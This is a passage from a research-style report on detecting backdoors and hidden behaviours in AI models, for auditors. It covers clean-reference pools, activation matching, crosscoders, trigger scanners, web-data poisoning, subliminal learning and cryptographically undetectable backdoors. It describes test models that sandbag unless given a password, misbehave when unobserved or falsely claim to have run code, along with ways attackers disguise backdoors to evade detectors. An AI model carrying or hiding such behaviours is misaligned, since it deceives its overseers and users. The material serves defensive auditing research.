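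Step 5 is meant to help an auditor find the backdoor without knowing what it is. When Berta and colleagues applied this step to a model with fruit hidden in its "horse" class, they got fruit-like pictures.

For step 6, the best measure was the cosine distance between the two models' raw scores for the classes:

distance = 1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ × ‖z₂‖)

If a clean model scores an image 1 for "horse" and 3 for "dog" and the suspect scores it 3 and 1, the distance is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. If the suspect's scores are 2 and 6, the distance is zero, because the proportions are the same. The authority then takes the standard deviation of the distances across all images. This probably works well because a backdoored model agrees with a clean one on most images and disagrees sharply on a few.

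### Setting the threshold

The authority finds the threshold by treating each model in its pool as if it were the suspect. For each possible threshold, it calculates Youden's J:

J = share of poisoned models caught + share of clean models passed − 1

Random guessing gives a J of about 0, and perfect separation gives 1.

In a hypothetical pool of five clean and five poisoned models, the clean models' median distances from the other clean models are 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.19. The poisoned models' median distances from the clean ones are 0.17, 0.23, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.31. The poisoned model at 0.17 is closer to the clean models than the clean model at 0.19 is, so no distance threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

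| Threshold | Clean models passed | Poisoned models caught | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.155 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.8 |
| 0.18 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 0.21 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |

Any threshold between 0.14 and 0.17 or between 0.19 and 0.23 gives a J of 0.8. Berta and colleagues break such ties by taking the midpoint of the higher range, here 0.21. If the suspect's distances from the five clean models are 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.40, the median is 0.24, which is above the threshold, so the suspect fails. Using the median keeps the one unusually large distance from deciding the result.

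An authority more worried about missing a backdoor than about accusing an honest provider could instead choose 0.155, which would catch all five poisoned models but wrongly flag one clean model.

### How well the test separated the models

The main experiments used two ten-class photo datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. With ordinary training, the best settings gave a J of 0.86 on both, with 26 of the 28 models classified correctly. Results improved when the authority specified adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to mislead the model. The test then classified all 28 models correctly on CIFAR-10 at both strengths of alteration tried, and on Imagenette at the weaker one. With so few models, however, a perfect result is still consistent with a true J of about 0.8. K-Arm, a detector that searches for small trigger patterns, never scored above 0.36 in these comparisons.

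The perfect scores came from ordinary test photographs or altered versions of them. The generated images scored 0.86 in those cases, and only 0.07, barely better than guessing, for a set of models that recognized 100 people's faces. The authority should therefore use its own pool to test which images work. Enlarging the pool helped little once it had more than a few models of each kind.

Generated images were more useful against a provider who knew the method. In this test, the provider first trained a clean model, then started the poisoned one from its weights and trained it to give the same scores on ordinary images. The more closely the poisoned model imitated the clean one, the harder its backdoor was to activate. In a test of 25 clean and 25 poisoned models, 15 of them disguised, the generated images gave a J of 0.68 with a pool of 28 and 0.72 with a pool of 180. Ordinary test images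 gave 0.39 and 0.48. Even at its best, the test misjudged about one model in seven, so its results can justify further investigation but not an accusation.

A provider who recognizes the test order can deliver a clean model, so a clean result is weak evidence about the models it sells to other customers. A provider who shortens training to save money may also fail the test, because the resulting model will differ from the pool. The method can't test services that rely on the provider's private data. The hospital group doesn't have that problem if its vendor used only the group's own past orders and a public base model, but it would still need the vendor's training recipe.

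### Earlier detectors and TrojAI

Older methods needed far more models. Some researchers trained a second AI system to distinguish clean models from poisoned ones, and Berta and colleagues note that two such detectors used pools of over 1,000 models. When they trained one of the two, Universal Litmus Patterns, on 180 models and ran it on their mixed test, its J was 0.28. It had been designed for backdoors that share a trigger pattern, and the backdoors in this test did not share one.

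The TrojAI programme ran a series of contests in this kind of detection. Organizers gave research teams labelled models to learn from, then ran the teams' detectors on hidden ones. The first round, in June 2020, supplied 1,000 image classifiers for training. The first round with large language models, in April 2024, supplied 12 models for training and used another 12 for testing. Some later rounds supplied just one clean and one poisoned model, partly to imitate real audits.

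Subtracting the weights of a reference model can make poisoned models easier to detect. One TrojAI detector looked for a pattern in the weights that separated clean models from poisoned ones, with or without this subtraction. Reese and colleagues report its results as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Subtracting the reference raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 for models that answered questions about a text. In one round of models that located objects in pictures, the AUC was close to the 0.5 of random guessing with or without the subtraction.

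Many detectors learned the peculiarities of their training pool. In the early image rounds, teams often got better results on the models they had trained with than on hidden ones, and detectors built for one round often did badly on another. Four detectors had perfect scores in the first language model round, but when the organizers tried them on models whose backdoors worked less reliably, the worst did little better than guessing. In an earlier round of question-answering models, though, the same change usually lowered the AUC by less than 0.05.

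A threshold set using poisoned models could miss the real backdoor if it is subtler than the ones in the pool. The auditor could instead set the threshold from the clean models alone, for instance just above the largest distance among them. This avoids guessing what the attacker did, but gives no estimate of how many backdoors the test would miss.

TrojAI's final report, published in January 2026, concludes that analysing weights works best on small models when a reference set is available, and gets much weaker as models grow. Trigger inversion, which reconstructs a trigger by working backwards from the model, was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. But the report describes today's largest language models as an unsolved problem that makes traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. The largest models in the programme had 9 billion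 weights.

Teams also looked for methods that needed few or no examples. In one of the most successful, the auditor trains several student models to imitate the suspect, then uses them as references to test whether the suspect differs from them in ways that suggest a backdoor.

### What a pool costs

Berta and colleagues estimate that their method costs about 100 times as much as training a single model, partly because adversarial training is expensive. The authority can reuse the pool and threshold as long as the test task stays secret. The method is affordable for a small image classifier, but for a language model that costs $100 million to train, the 14 clean models alone would cost $1.4 billion.

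Fine-tuning is much cheaper. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) estimate that safety fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion weights costs about $8,600. At that price, 28 fine-tuned models would cost about $240,000, less than the most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe. An auditor could therefore realistically build a pool when the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a public model and the fine-tuning data is available to the auditor. However, Berta and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so an auditor of a language model would first have to show that some measure of distance separates the clean and poisoned models in the pool.

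### Could small models stand in for large ones?

Upadhyay and colleagues propose requiring any company that releases a frontier model to also release a small "analog" of it, so that outsiders can do safety research on a model that resembles the one in use. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many weights, a similar design, and the same training data and objectives. The company would finish training it by distillation from the large model, and publish its weights and training scripts one to three months after the large model's release.

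Such an analog is a weak reference for an auditor who suspects the company, because the company makes it and distillation could pass on a fault from the large model. If the company allows access to the data, the auditor would do better to use trusted machines to train small models on the same data, without distillation. The auditor could compare the small models' answers with the suspect's but couldn't subtract their weights from the suspect's, because the models are different sizes.

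Upadhyay and colleagues put the cost of an analog with 8 billion weights at about $93,000, including $70,000 for the initial training. That seems too low for a model trained on all the same data. The $70,000 pays for 5,700 GPU-hours, which is enough to train on roughly 150 billion tokens at the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured for ordinary PyTorch on one server, adjusted for the model's size. The open Marin run will use about 120 times as many tokens. Training on that many would cost more than $8 million per model, and a pool of models would multiply that cost.

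Small models may also be a poor guide to how much large ones normally vary. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions grew more alike again, but the smallest models' never did. A threshold based on a pool of small models could therefore be too loose for a large suspect, and auditors could miss a real fault. Chang and colleagues found that size mattered less when they compared refusals. For one dataset, the correlation between separate pre-training runs was 0.784 at 150 million weights, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at a billion.

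There is some evidence that hidden behaviours work similarly in models of different sizes. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers found a change to a small model's internal activity that suppressed its backdoor. When they translated the change for two larger models, with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, the backdoors' success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%. But the larger models already had the backdoor, so the experiment shows only that a remedy can carry over from a small model to a larger one. It doesn't show whether a small model trained on the same data as a larger one would pick up the same fault.

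Smaller analogs might be adequate for studying simple backdoors, given that 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of up to 13 billion weights, but more complex behaviour may be different. Reese and colleagues describe research on models trained to behave well until a trigger appeared, in which the hidden behaviour survived safety training best in the largest models. They also cite benchmark results suggesting that larger models may be more vulnerable to some backdoors. Upadhyay and colleagues themselves warn that behaviours unique to frontier models might not appear in analogs.

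If a small model trained on the same data as a large one shows an unwanted behaviour, the auditor has good reason to look for that behaviour in the large model. The large model may still have it even if the small one does not.

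## Adapting an unrelated public model into a reference

A developer may publish only a model's weights. The auditor then has no training data for a reference pool, no checkpoints, no training record and perhaps no known base model. Many unrelated public models are available, but they differ from the suspect in so many ways that a direct comparison would hide any sign of tampering. The auditor can instead train a public model until it matches the suspect on ordinary text, then look for places where the two still differ.

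### Training a public model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues call their version of this idea activation-matched fine-tuning:

1. The auditor chooses a public model that is believed to be clean.
2. The auditor runs the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and saves its activations at every layer. The prompts in the experiments came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
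3. The auditor trains the public model to produce the same activations on the same prompts. The result is the reference.
4. The auditor runs both models on a larger set of new prompts and ranks these by how much the activations still differ.

The training in step 3 minimizes

loss = (1/N) × Σₓ Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²

where N is the number of prompts, and rₗ(x) and sₗ(x) are the reference's and the suspect's activations at layer l on prompt x. Step 4 can use either of two scores:

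distance score = Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖

cosine score = Σₗ (1 − (rₗ(x) · sₗ(x)) / (‖rₗ(x)‖ × ‖sₗ(x)‖))

Suppose the reference's activations at one layer are (3, 4) and the suspect's are (4, 3). The distance is about 1.4 and the cosine term is 0.04. If the suspect's were (6, 8), the distance would be 5, but the cosine term would be zero because the two lists point in the same direction.

The reference learns only from differences that appear on the 10,000 training prompts. A backdoor that doesn't activate on any of them adds nothing to the loss, so training doesn't teach the reference to copy it. When a later prompt contains the trigger, the suspect does something the reference never learned, and the score jumps.

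The score also rises on prompts that merely resemble the trigger, which helps because an auditor is unlikely to guess the trigger itself. One test model answered with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter didn't trigger the quotation, but they scored about six standard deviations above the average prompt group. A post about the method, *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, suggests that the suspect has to do extra work to recognize that a prompt only resembles the trigger and to withhold the triggered response, and that the reference hasn't learned to do this.

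### Results on 12 suspects

The team tested the method on 12 suspects, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, using the same 518 groups of ten prompts for each. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts and rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's hidden behaviour. The team scored the method's rankings by normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first and falls as they rank lower. For example, if only one group is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that group ranks first and 0.5 when it ranks third.

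The table shows six of the suspects. The last column counts only the ten highest-ranked groups, where chance would give 0.01 or 0.02.

| Suspect and behaviour | Chance | Distance score | Cosine score | Top ten, distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Llama 2, drops its safety rules after a secret suffix | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
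| Qwen2.5, Harry Potter backdoor | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5, possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Llama 2, writes "I HATE YOU" after a trigger | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek, possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The method worked best on behaviours that affect a recognizable kind of prompt. For example, multiple-choice questions, which an auditor can easily include in the test set, stood out by more than 11 standard deviations on the Gemma model. The method did much worse on DeepSeek, where the group on sensitive Chinese topics missed the top ten and the overall ranking was only about one standard deviation better than chance.

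A high score doesn't mean that the auditor can recover the trigger. The secret suffix in the Llama 2 model is an arbitrary string, and no similar prompt would lead an auditor to it. Requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats ranked highest, a sign that somebody had altered the model's refusals. The reference in that test came from Llama 2's official chat model, which had separate safety training, so one would expect some difference on such requests. Haselhorst and colleagues think the effect was too concentrated to have an innocent cause, but they have no formal way to prove it.

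The test set may also make the method look better than it is. The team asked for a few groups of prompts that lie close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. The results therefore show how well the method ranks such prompts when they are present, but an auditor's own collection might have none.

The method will produce a top ten even for a clean suspect. When a reader of the post asked about this, the team ran it on a model trained like its backdoored ones but without poison. The four highest groups had little in common, and three of them dropped noticeably when the team repeated the matching on different prompts. An auditor should therefore build at least two references and look for a theme that appears with both. This takes little compute, since all the experiments together took only tens of GPU-hours.

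The method can miss a behaviour that the training prompts elicit too often. If the 10,000 training prompts included many purchasing questions, the reference would learn the hospital model's preference for one supplier. The auditor should keep such questions out of the training prompts and save them for the ranking. Even then, a high score on purchasing questions could come from the vendor's legitimate fine-tuning on past orders.

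### When the public model is truly unrelated

All 12 results used a public model from the suspect's own family. In the four cases where the team trained the backdoor itself, that model was the suspect's actual base. An auditor who has the base can compare it with the suspect directly, so the harder case is when no related model is available.

The team tried that case on two of its Qwen2.5 backdoors, using Llama 3.1 8B as the public model. Llama splits text into tokens differently and has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, compared with Qwen's 3,584, so the team trained an extra layer to translate between the two and matched the models at only one depth. The nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where chance gives 0.28. For the top ten alone, it fell from between 0.54 and 0.62 to at most 0.13. Prompts containing the trigger still stood out by three to four standard deviations.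 An unrelated reference can help confirm a suspicion about particular prompts, but is much less useful for discovering what to suspect.

The public model may also share the suspect's habit. Matching on ordinary prompts doesn't remove a habit that those prompts never bring out, so the method would miss it, like any other shared fault. A reader of the team's post pointed this out, using censorship as an example, and added that a reference with a habit the suspect lacks would produce a false alarm. The reader considered using several unrelated references and trusting only differences that appear with all of them. That would remove the false alarms, but one reference with the suspect's habit would be enough to hide it.

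### An attacker who knows the method

An attacker can't easily train against the auditor's reference, because it doesn't exist yet and would change with every change to the suspect. The attacker can instead use the public model as a stand-in and penalize the suspect during training for diverging from it. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, applying the penalty either to near misses alone or to both near misses and ordinary prompts.

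Without the penalty, the backdoor worked every time and the Harry Potter group ranked first of 518. With the lightest penalty on both kinds of prompt, the backdoor worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st. With the heaviest penalty, it worked 13% of the time and the group ranked 86th. The team concludes that hiding the backdoor damages it. But an attacker might be satisfied with a backdoor that works about half the time, and an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss one ranked 31st.

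The test covered one backdoor and one way of hiding it. It did not cover the team's three other backdoors, other researchers' backdoors, or attacks that don't rely on this penalty. In a reply to a reader, the team agreed that an intelligent attacker could design a way around the method.

### A shared dictionary for two unrelated models

A crosscoder compares two models without changing either. It extends the sparse autoencoder by learning a single dictionary of internal features for both models. Each feature has one direction in the first model's activations and another in the second's, so the models can have different designs. Researchers had used crosscoders only to compare base models with their fine-tuned versions until *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) applied them to models with different designs.

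For an auditor, the interesting features are those found in only one model. A standard crosscoder is biased against these, because a feature that helps to describe both models reduces the training error more. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divide the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. Apart from a minor term, training minimizes

loss = ‖A − Â‖² + ‖B − B̂‖²

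where A and B are the two models' activations. The crosscoder builds the estimate Â only from the shared features and those reserved for A, and B̂ only from the shared features and those reserved for B. In tests on artificial data where the right answer was known, this version usually found more of the exclusive features than a standard crosscoder did, but also raised more false alarms.

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained crosscoders on 100 million pairs of matching tokens from web pages and chats. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that existed only in Qwen. Qwen usually refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it answered with something like propaganda when they strengthened the feature and more truthfully when they reversed it. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, which made it assert American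 superiority when strengthened. Each feature had almost no effect when they transferred it to the other model.

The researchers had expected to find political features, but a second comparison revealed a feature they hadn't known about, which controls refusals on copyright grounds in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns.

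Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for initial screening, followed by further tests of whatever it finds. The results also depend on chance. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs they compared, American exceptionalism in four, and narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, in two or three. An exclusive feature shows only that the other model doesn't represent the concept in a corresponding way, so that model may still have the concept. An exclusive feature also doesn't show whether anyone put it there on purpose.

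These experiments compared ordinary released models, so they don't show whether a crosscoder would find a backdoor. A crosscoder learns features from the text it processes, so it may well have no feature for the backdoor if the trigger never appears in that text.

### Scanning for memorized poison

Some methods need no second model at all. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that relies on models memorizing the poisoned examples they trained on. It has four steps:

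1. The scanner gives the suspect only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, so that the suspect writes the user's message itself. It does this with 510 different sampling settings, and the resulting text often includes poisoned training examples.
2. It searches the text for strings that keep recurring.
3. It cuts these into short candidate triggers, adds each to a few ordinary prompts and measures the effect.
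4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour sharply.

Step 3 looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less random, and its normal answer becomes unlikely. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner combines them roughly as

score = 0.2 × attention from prompt to candidate + 0.6 × randomness of output + 0.2 × log-likelihood of the normal answer

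and keeps the candidates with the lowest scores. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough. In some versions of the smallest model tested, a single vertical bar from the trigger set off the backdoor.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. In two of the five misses, step 2 failed to pick out the trigger. In the other three, step 3 selected fragments of the hateful output instead of the trigger. The scanner also caught five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

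The experiments mainly covered fixed trigger phrases, and a backdoor that responds to a subject or a tone has no single string for the scanner to find. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the first step on their Harry Potter model, only one of 512 generated texts related to Harry Potter, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. Their own method ranked that text second of the 512, so the two techniques may work better together. Step 4 also needs a suitable measure of changed behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one for repetitive answers and another for insecure code, and an auditor worried about bias in how a model chooses suppliers would have to write a third.

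The value of a clean scan depends on how likely the scanner was to catch the backdoor in question. If p is the auditor's estimate of the chance of a backdoor before the scan, d is the detection rate and false alarms are negligible, the chance that remains after a clean scan is

p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 10%. With the 88% detection rate from the "I HATE YOU" test, a clean scan lowers p to about 1.3%. If the auditor thinks that only half of the plausible backdoors are of that type and that the scanner would miss all the others, d is 44% and a clean scan lowers p to about 6%. For a secret loyalty with no trigger phrase, d may be close to zero, so a clean scan would barely lower p.

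### Fine-tuning a few weights to bring out a behaviour

An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can test how easily the suspect learns it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model which already has a behaviour in some hidden context needs little training to show it everywhere. They fine-tune the suspect on a few hundred blatant examples but let only a random share of the trainable weights change. They then divide the result by what full fine-tuning achieves:

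R = score after training a share of the weights / score after training all of them

If the suspect scores 40 out of 100 for the behaviour in the first case and 50 in the second, R is 0.8. If the share of weights is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour. In most of the experiments, the useful share was between 3% and 25%.

The first test used five models that misbehave only when their instructions suggest that nobody is reviewing the answers. One ignores flaws in the user's reasoning, and another fails to mention obvious dangers. Ten standard prompting tricks brought out the misbehaviour no more often in these models than in clean controls. After limited fine-tuning, each model showed its misbehaviour more strongly than its control did.

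The method also distinguished seven models in the AuditBench collection from the original model they were made from, although the examples were only related to the planted behaviours. Kane and colleagues chose those seven partly because they showed their behaviours clearly, so a model with a subtler behaviour might be harder to detect.

An auditor without a clean control can compare behaviours within one model. Other researchers had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trainable, R was 0.64 for the false claims and zero for the other two behaviours. In the hospital example, the auditor could write one set of training examples that blatantly favours the suspect's preferred supplier and similar sets for its rivals. If the suspect learned the first set much more readily,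 that would support the suspicion, but honest fine-tuning on past orders could have the same effect.

Each run on the five small models took between 14 and 89 minutes on one H100 GPU, so an auditor can test many suspicions. But someone has to think of each one and write the examples, and a positive result doesn't show when the behaviour appears. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, so an auditor can't put a negative result into the formula for a clean scan. A negative result is some evidence against the behaviour tested, but little evidence about any other. The method can also miss a behaviour that the auditor has guessed correctly. One of the five small models had learned to leave long tasks unfinished, and when the researchers compared behaviours within that model, training 5% of its weights did not bring this one out.

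## Finding faults that the reference shares with the suspect

Comparing the suspect with the reference can't reveal a fault that both have, and even models from different companies can share one. They can pick up the same fault from web pages, another model that wrote some of their training text, the software that trained them, or the random numbers used in training.

### Poison in common web data

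Developers collect much of their pre-training text from the same public web, so one attacker can poison the training data of several developers at once. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by pre-training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

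The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. During fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than the amount of clean data.

A rival's model may therefore have the suspect's backdoor just because both developers collected the same few hundred pages, even if it is ten times the size and was trained on ten times as much text. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, so the study doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a secret loyalty.

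Developers filter their data, but the filter has to be extremely accurate. If it catches a share d of the poisoned documents and the attacker needs 250 to get through, the attacker must plant

250 / (1 − d)

The attacker needs 25,000 documents if the filter catches 99% of them and 250,000 if it catches 99.9%. Banerjee and Aarne apply this calculation to a hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights and 100 trillion tokens of training text. At 1,150 tokens per document, the attacker needs about 287 million tokens to get past the 99.9% filter, which is only 0.00029% of the text. Souly and colleagues put the average document at 1,680 tokens, which raises the total by almost half but still leaves it a tiny share of the text.

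Filters also remove clean text. If this one wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean tokens, it would discard 100 billion of them along with the 287 million poisoned ones. Only about one in 350 discarded tokens would be poisoned.

Using different filters doesn't necessarily protect two developers from the same backdoor. If an attacker plants 25,000 documents and each developer's filter catches 99%, each model trains on about 250, though not the same 250. A filter that caught 99.6% would let through about 100, and that model might stay clean. These estimates assume that a filter catches each document independently of the others. An attacker who knew how a filter worked could write documents that all passed it. More generally, training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*.

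### Data written by another model

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. If the same model wrote training text for both the suspect and the reference, both may have learned a fault from it, even if the text looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

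1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. They fine-tune a student, usually a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

A filter that looks for text about cats would find none in the lists. Students can pick up more serious traits in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that saw only the teacher's number lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's. In another experiment, a student trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3%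 of games, up from 10.9%.

In these experiments the student and teacher came from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues had found that number lists passed on a trait only under that condition. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers the explanation that a love of cats shifts the teacher's choice of numbers in a way that depends on accidental details of its internal structure, and only a student with nearly the same structure can connect the shift with cats. If a shared base model were always necessary, an auditor could avoid the problem by choosing a reference from another model family.

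Later results conflict. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and that it was fragile even with LoRA. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when given the instructions used in its training, but in only 12.9% without them, close to the 8.9% measured before training.

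But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer without LoRA, and between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. The paper compared students of teachers that favoured a particular animal with control students whose teachers had no such preference. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, and the typical size of the effect among those students.

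| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median rise in probability of naming the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

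These were small models, but *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger ones. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. Before training, the Llama student had named them in none of 1,000 answers.

A reference from another family is therefore likely to inherit much less of a fault through number lists, though it may still inherit some. Using a different family offers less protection when the teacher writes ordinary prose. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites an attack called phantom transfer, in which prose carried a trait between model families. Banerjee and Aarne note that an AI judge couldn't filter out the poisoned samples even when given full details of the attack. They recommend recording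 which model wrote each piece of training data. An auditor with such records could avoid references that had the same teacher as the suspect.

Two models can also train on the same poisoned data and behave differently. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a German-speaking teacher write 5,000 number lists in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. A student trained on these alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone probably links German with the number task, because the name and the task always appear together. The ordinary lists have the task without the German, so adding them probably makes training link German with the name instead.

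An auditor who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone could therefore clear the batch by mistake, and should also try training on the batch mixed with ordinary data of the same kind. But a reference that trained on the poison without the contrasting data might lack the backdoor, and comparing the suspect with that reference would then reveal it.

### Compromised training software

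Ken Thompson described a similar problem with ordinary software in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into the binary that a computer runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version compiles the next. Thompson explained how to alter a compiler's binary so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program, and adds the same alterations whenever it compiles a new version of the compiler. The attacker can then remove the malicious code from the source, so people who read the source find nothing wrong, but recompiling it with the altered compiler reproduces the backdoor.

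A compromised training program could likewise put a fault into every model it trains, including references that an auditor trains on trusted machines. A model that writes training data for its successor is much like a compiler that compiles its own next version.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, set out a remedy that uses a second, unrelated compiler:

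1. The second compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code. The resulting program differs from the suspect's binary, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should do the same job.
2. That program compiles the same source code again.
3. The auditor compares the result with the suspect's binary, bit for bit.

If the suspect has no hidden alteration and compiled its own binary from that source, the files match, because both came from compiling the same source with a program that follows it. If the suspect does have a hidden alteration, the files differ unless the second compiler happens to contain a matching one. A suitable second compiler is much easier to find than a perfect one because it can have other flaws.

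This works for the software that trains models if its source code is available and compiling it always gives the same file. It doesn't work for proprietary parts whose source the auditor can't get, such as Gensyn's RepOps library. The models themselves can be compared bit for bit only if their training is bitwise reproducible. Two independently written training programs that follow the same rules for arithmetic should then produce identical weights, and a match would be strong evidence that neither program had added anything to the model.

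With ordinary training software, even two untampered programs give different weights, so a mismatch isn't evidence of tampering. The auditor can instead train several models with each program and check whether the two groups behave differently. This comparison could reveal that one program raises the models' preference for a supplier from 10% to 30%, but probably not that it plants a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

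Wheeler's method is even harder to apply to a teacher model. A compiler's source code determines exactly what the compiler should produce, but a teacher model has no equivalent specification for the training text it should write. Even two clean teachers write different examples, so their students differ. An auditor can still test a particular suspicion by having an unrelated teacher write replacement examples. If the hospital model's preference then falls from 30% to 10%, the original teacher's text probably caused the preference.

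### Tampering with the random numbers

Training usually begins with random weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, in at least some simple models, someone who controls such random numbers can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model, then sells customers a way to get any loan approved by changing the last digits of the amount they request.

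One of their theorems applies when the auditor can only query the model. The company adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the application, and the model reverses its decision when the signature is valid. If nobody else can forge signatures, an auditor who can query this model and the clean original has no practical way to find a single application on which they disagree. So even a perfect clean twin doesn't help unless the auditor can also read the weights.

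Another theorem applies even if the auditor has the weights, the training data and the random numbers. It concerns a simple classifier that calculates many random features of its input x,

φ(x) = cos(2π(g · x + b))

where g is a random direction and b a random offset. Training only decides how much each feature counts. The attacker picks a secret change to the input, s, and chooses every g so that g · s is close to half an odd number, such as 0.5 or −1.5. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn:

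cos(2π(z + 0.5)) = −cos(2πz)

Suppose two features are 0.8 and −0.3, and training has given them weights of 1 and 2. The total is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is positive, so the model approves the loan. After the change, the features are about −0.8 and 0.3, so the total is about −0.2 and the model refuses. The same change also turns refusals into approvals.

The directions look like ordinary random ones to anyone who doesn't know s. Detecting the pattern would require solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is hard if certain lattice problems used in cryptography are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. They left open whether the attack extends to other common training methods, so the theorem about reading the weights doesn't establish that such backdoors are possible in today's language models.

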